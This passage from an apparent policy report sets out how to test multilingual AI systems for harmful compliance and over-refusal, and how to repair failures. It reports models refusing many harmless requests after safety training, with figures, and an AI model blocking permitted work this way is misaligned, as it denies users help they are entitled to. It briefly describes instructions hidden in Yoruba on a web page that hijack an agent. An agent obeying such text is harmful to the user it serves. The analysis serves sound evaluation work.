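If $m_\ell$ is the rate at which the model alone gives harmful answers and $f_\ell$ is the share of those answers that the filter misses, the rate for the finished product is

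$$h_\ell = m_\ell \times f_\ell$$

The 1% rate in English and the 12% rate in Yoruba might arise like this:

| | Model alone | Missed by the filter | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Yoruba with a filter as good as in English | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Yoruba with a model as good as in English | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Either repair would meet the 5% limit, and the developer can choose the cheaper one. Without separate results, the developer would know only that something was wrong in Yoruba. Testers have to measure $f_\ell$ on the answers that the model's own training fails to prevent, because a filter that catches 80% of all harmful requests may catch a much smaller share of these, particularly if the model and the filter were trained on similar English examples.

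Filters also add refusals. If the model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 10% of the rest, the total is 14.5%, which is over a 10% limit that the model alone would meet. Other tests can leave out blocked requests. Anthropic's knowledge scores, for example, exclude questions that a safety filter blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions for a given score, so they don't measure over-refusal.

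The limit for ordinary users should apply to the finished product, because that is what they use. For an open-weight model, the misuse limit should apply to the model alone, since anyone who downloads it can run it without filters.

An attacker can hide instructions in Yoruba on a web page that an AI agent reads while carrying out a task for an English speaker. If the agent follows them, testers who sort results only by the user's language would record a failure in English and might never find its cause.

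### What it costs

Suppose a test uses 1,000 harmful requests in each of five categories, plus 1,000 harmless ones. That produces 6,000 answers in each language. If native speakers take three minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 300 hours for one language and 1,200 for four, not counting the time to write and check the prompts. A good LLM judge can reduce the grading time, but it saves least in languages where it makes many mistakes.

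Besides money, safety tests about weapons need people who know both the language and the science, and the Forum expects such people to be scarce. Export controls may restrict who can see the prompts, and each translator or online translation service adds a way for dangerous details to leak. The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes bring together local experts and provide secure facilities, which would also let several developers share the cost.

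To protect users equally, a limited budget should go first to supported languages with many users and to sensitive uses such as health advice. The number of ordinary users is irrelevant to preventing misuse, because an attacker can switch languages. Another thousand tests in English do little to stop an attacker who can use Yoruba if nobody has tested it.

### A specimen clause

This clause is for a public agency buying a four-language chatbot. The numbers are examples, and the annexes would contain the details.

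| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests for which the service gives help that it should withhold. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For limit (b), an incoherent or irrelevant answer counts as a refusal. |
| Groups | Limits (a) and (b) apply separately to English, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, including the scripts and mixed forms in Annex A. Limit (c) applies to these and to any other language in which the model passes the comprehension test in Annex B. |
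| Threshold | (a) Harmful compliance of at most 5% in each of the five categories in Annex C. (b) Over-refusal of at most 10%. (c) No substantial help with the weapons and cyber attacks in Annex D. |
| Test | An independent tester uses 1,000 new harmful requests per category and 1,000 new harmless requests in each of the four languages. Native speakers check the requests and grade the answers. The service meets (a) and (b) only if the upper 95% confidence bound is no higher than the limit. For (c), qualified experts attack the service for 40 hours in each language. The tester also reports results for the model without its filters. |
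| Consequence | If the service fails (a) or (b) in a language, the supplier may not offer it in that language until it passes a new test. If it fails (c) in any language, the supplier may not offer it in any language until it passes. The supplier must repeat all the tests before changing the model or its filters. |

The upper confidence bound is the highest true rate still compatible with the results. With 1,000 requests, a service meets limit (a) if it gives at most 38 harmful answers in a category, and limit (b) if it refuses at most 84 harmless requests. If the results were independent, a service with a true harmful compliance rate of 3% in each of the 20 combinations of language and category would pass all of them only a little over a quarter of the time. At 2%, it would almost always pass.

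The chatbot in the four-language example would fail in Yoruba before its retraining because of harmful compliance, and afterwards because of over-refusal. It would probably fail in Swahili too, because with a true rate of 4% in every category, it would have only about a 40% chance of passing each one.

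## What can be done when a group falls below the floor

When a system performs below the floor for one group, its developer can retrain it, add safeguards around it, or stop offering it to that group. Retraining can bring large gains, but the wrong method can leave the worst-served group with even more errors. Withdrawing the system protects people only if they have something better to use.

Testers should first check that the failure is real. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected faulty translations in a multilingual test and fixed the program that extracts each model's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in French rose from 82.4% to 98.8%, and Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. Most of Gemma's gain came from fixing the program. Neither model had changed, so retraining Gemma in Bengali would have been an expensive response to errors in the test.

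### Training on the worst group's errors

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, reduces the error of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that works for large neural networks. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

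where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $L_g$ is its average loss on training examples from group $g$. The loss is a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. This is minimax applied to training loss, so in principle no model with equal losses could do better for any group.

Training goes in rounds:

1. Give every group the same weight, $q_g$.
2. Measure the model's loss on some examples from each group.
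3. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, $\sum_g q_g L_g$.
5. Go back to step 2.

The constant $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one round the second group's weight is 0.60, and after another round with the same losses it is 0.69. Once the second group's loss drops below the first group's, its weight starts to decrease. These updates add less than 5% to the training time.

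Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on data with misleading patterns. In one set of 4,795 bird photographs, most waterbirds appeared against water and only 56 images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could score well by looking at the background. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group, after the researchers had tuned each method:

| Task | Ordinary training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
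|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. On the two image tasks, equal sampling, which is simpler, produced most of the same gain in worst-group accuracy.

The gains from group DRO depend on strong regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can memorise every example, which brings the training loss near zero for all groups and leaves no worst group to favour. With normal settings, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. When the researchers made the penalty on large parameter values a thousand times stronger, group DRO reached 86.7% and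 ordinary training 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

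Newer results are mixed. In an experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with a newer variant. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that group DRO also helped a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though a modified version had losses about a third lower. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point to independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes does as well as the specialised methods. A developer who has just failed a floor for a small group usually has very few examples from that group, and Delzer and Bender also found that developers in this position can't reliably choose settings such as the strength of the penalty.

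Group DRO can also favour the wrong group, because a high loss doesn't always mean poor service. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained two speech recognition models on sets of six languages. Longer recordings tend to have a higher loss in these models. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-served languages. In 14 comparisons with ordinary training, group DRO raised the average error rate every time and the worst language's error rate seven times.

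Bartelds and colleagues fixed this by comparing batches of similar total length and by slowing the growth of weights that were already large. The worst language's error rate then fell in all 14 comparisons. In the most successful one, the share of wrong characters in Cantonese fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, though the transcripts would still be useless.

### Collecting more data

More data can also make results worse for the worst-served group. For two of their sets of languages, Bartelds and colleagues added all the extra recordings they had, which were unevenly spread across the languages. With ordinary training, the worst language's error rate rose in all four comparisons, for example from 49.4% to 66.9% in Cantonese.

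Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found similar problems in intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, the extra data improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients but usually lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding only patients from the target group did not reliably help that group either.

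Accuracy was lowest in groups where a model predicted the outcome much more or less often than it occurred. This may be why the best results came from combining new data with calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs.

The group that fails a test may not be the right one to rebalance in the training data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray program that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help, because the program was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. In the paper's own experiments, some ways of dividing people into groups gave worse results than doing nothing.

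A developer should look for the cause of a failure before paying for data. If group labels already exist, equal sampling and group DRO are easy enough to try first. Either way, the developer has to check every group after each change. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) shows that different ways of balancing the data can greatly change worst-group accuracy while barely changing the average.

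### Safety training in more languages

Small models often register that a request in a low-resource language is harmful and answer it anyway, as Aziz and colleagues found. The obvious repair is to train them to refuse in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tried this in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled, and trained them to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still succeeded in the six lower-resource languages, which included Polish, Slovenian and Latvian:

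| Languages in the training data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

If the limit were 5% in every language, the larger model would fail in four languages after training only in English, but pass in all 12 after training in all 12. In Slovenian, its rate fell from 19.8% to 1.5%. Some of this gain may come from having more data, since the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English set.

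Of these three options, English-only training worked best for the smaller model, though training on the other 11 languages without English did slightly better (2.9%). After English-only training, the smaller model often replied in the wrong language, particularly to questions in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked the models' knowledge and fluency after training, but not how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

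*How I Aligned Your Model* measures both errors. Its researchers trained small open models in 44 languages, first on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and then on pairs of the model's own answers, one better than the other. These are averages over many languages, before and after both stages:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
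| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

The second stage mattered a great deal because, after the first, Llama refused 14.1% of harmless requests and Olmo refused 28.4%. The models improved almost as much in languages that were not in the training data as in those that were, which is encouraging for languages with no safety data.

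Olmo's repair would fail a 10% limit on over-refusal. After Llama's repair, its over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on a separate test, although the repair otherwise looks successful. Both tests are imprecise because the researchers judged about a fifth of the prompts in the separate test to be harmful, and human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in the researchers' own test. More selective training may reduce the side effects. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) adjusted only the parts of a model that it linked to safety across languages, and refusals of harmless requests stayed close to their original level.

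### Safeguards around the system

If retraining fails or takes too long, a developer can translate each request into English and check it with an English filter. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of filters for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. But translation introduces mistakes. *X-Guard* (2025) detects the language of a text, translates it and then checks it. Across 132 languages, it was right only 70.4% of the time.

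A filter can't catch a harmful request if the translator turns it into a harmless one, as happened to the hot-wiring question in Bengali. Translation can also remove context. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that it made hateful memes harder for both large and small models to detect. *CultureGuard* (2025) checks its training data for such errors by translating each text back into English and comparing its safety label with the original's. This check doesn't work for a live request in Yoruba, because there is no English original to compare it with.

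Translation also costs money. For reasoning problems given to a small model, *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) estimates that translating every query doubled the total cost, to about 0.4 cents. A multilingual filter avoids that expense. *CREST* (2025) trained one on 13 languages with the aim of covering 100, but a buyer would still need test results for each language they need it to cover.

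Making an existing filter stricter is even cheaper. But Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that if the filter can't tell harm from ordinary speech in a language, making it stricter silences more of that language's speakers.

Another fallback is to send requests in the failing language to a more capable model. This costs more per request, and a model that is better on average may be no better for the group that needs it. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. The more capable systems were better at separating harmful from harmless messages in nine of the languages but still performed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

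A person who speaks the language may answer better than the chatbot, but hiring enough people is expensive. If a service gets 20,000 requests a day in Yoruba and each takes three minutes, answering them takes 1,000 hours of work a day. Sending people only the 5% that the chatbot is most likely to get wrong reduces this to 50 hours. However, a program has to pick out those requests, and it may be weak in Yoruba for the same reasons as the chatbot. Staff who work only during the day also can't help someone in crisis at night.

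The easiest measure is to limit what the label claims, as the FDA can do for a medical device. A warning that a program is unreliable for some patients helps a hospital that reads it and has another way to examine them, but it does little for a patient who never sees the label. A similar warning on a language model would not stop an attacker, who might even use it to find the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest.

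### Withdrawing the service

Suppose an eye-screening program detects 70 of every 100 cases of disease in one group of patients, and the floor is 85. In a city hospital, doctors could examine the same patients and find 90. Withdrawing the program for that group would let 20 more patients get treatment, but would take more of the doctors' time.

In a rural clinic with no eye doctor, without the program, perhaps 20 of the 100 would eventually reach a distant hospital because their sight was failing. Withdrawing the program would then leave 50 more people undiagnosed, even if none of the 30 it wrongly cleared ever sought help. But if the program found only 15 cases, its false reassurance could make it worse than no program, even at this clinic.

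Safety filters raise the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. Switching off a weak filter in a conflict like this leaves people with even less protection, unless human moderators take over.

When a service has no good substitute, a regulator or buyer has three main alternatives to immediate withdrawal. The first is to set a deadline for the developer to repair the service while it keeps running. This works best with a lower temporary floor, say 65 of every 100 cases for the rural clinic, and a date on which permission ends automatically. Without that date, the developer can keep asking for extensions while patients suffer from the delay.

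A waiver lets people use the service after learning how badly it works for them. The notice has to be in their own language and give a figure they can use, such as "this test misses three in ten cases". Consent means little if the only other choice is no test, so a waiver should expire and the clinic should still refer patients with symptoms. Waivers are also unsuitable for dangerous misuse, since a user can't accept the risk of a chemical attack on behalf of the victims.

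The third alternative is to make the provider supply a substitute, such as a human captioner or a weekly visit from an eye doctor. This protects the group best and gives the provider a financial reason to fix the system. But if the substitute costs more than the contract is worth, the provider may leave or never bid. A public buyer can reduce that risk by stating this requirement in the tender and paying part of the cost for small groups.

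A deadline combined with a visiting doctor seems better than a waiver for the rural clinic, but there is little reason to wait in the city hospital's case.

### Passing without improving

A provider facing these costs may look for an easier way to pass, such as redefining the groups. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help 12% of the time in Yoruba and 2% of the time in each of Hausa, Igbo and Twi. If the provider tests the four together in equal numbers as "West African languages", the combined rate is 4.5%, which passes a limit of 5%. The contract should fix the groups before testing and let the provider split groups but not merge them.

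The provider could also meet the floor by dropping Yoruba from the list of supported languages. A rule that covers every language above a certain share of traffic isn't enough to prevent this, because people stop using a service that doesn't understand them, and their language's share then falls. The buyer should base the list on the languages spoken by the people the service is meant for. The provider should not be able to remove a language without the buyer's permission and another way to serve the people who speak it.

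If the only limit is on harmful help, a system can meet it by refusing nearly everything. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4% of translated harmful requests in one test but refused 31.8% of the matched harmless ones. Adding a limit on over-refusal in each language prevents this. Transferring every Yoruba speaker to a human queue that nobody answers has the same effect as refusing them, so a transfer should count as a refusal if no one replies within a set time.

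A provider can hide poor performance more subtly by reporting only one kind of error. Sabadin and colleagues found that when a report covers only false alarms, the language a system understands worst can appear to get the fairest treatment. Overall accuracy can also mislead. According to *SingGuard* (2026), several filters flag too little text outside English, which makes their accuracy look good while they miss much of the harm. Providers should have to publish separate figures for missed harm and false alarms in each language.

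### Monitoring after release

A pass applies only to the version tested. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues gave the MultiJail prompts to 13 models. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 17.4 points more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while Llama 4 did so 1.1 points less often. Changing the model can therefore remove a gap or create one. New filters, translation programs and standing instructions can do the same, so the system should be retested after any of these changes.

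A full test after every small update would be slow, but a short one can detect a large drop in performance. Suppose the harmful compliance rate in Yoruba is 3%, and testers raise an alarm if 200 new requests produce 12 or more harmful answers. A false alarm would occur about 2% of the time. The test would almost always detect an increase to 12%, but it would detect an increase to 5% only about 30% of the time, so full tests are still necessary at regular intervals and after major changes.

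Complaints can reveal problems that no test covered, if the provider counts them by language and divides by the number of users. If 700,000 English speakers send 140 complaints and 20,000 Yoruba speakers send 10, the Yoruba rate is two and a half times as high (5 per 10,000 users against 2). A low rate is weak evidence that the system works well for a group, because the complaint form may exist only in English, people may not know that an answer was wrong, and an attacker who gets help with a weapon won't report it. Providers should run a new test when a group's complaint rate is unusually high, and should still test groups that rarely complain.

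The provider should pay for retesting after its own updates, since it decides when to make them, but the buyer or regulator should choose the tester. The cost should be spread across all of a service's users, not charged to each language separately. If native speakers need 300 hours to grade a full test and earn $30 an hour, grading costs $9,000 per language. Charged separately, that would be about 1 cent per user for 700,000 English speakers but 45 cents per user for 20,000 Yoruba speakers, which would give the provider a reason to drop Yoruba. If the service has four languages and a million users in total, grading all four would cost less than 4 cents per user.
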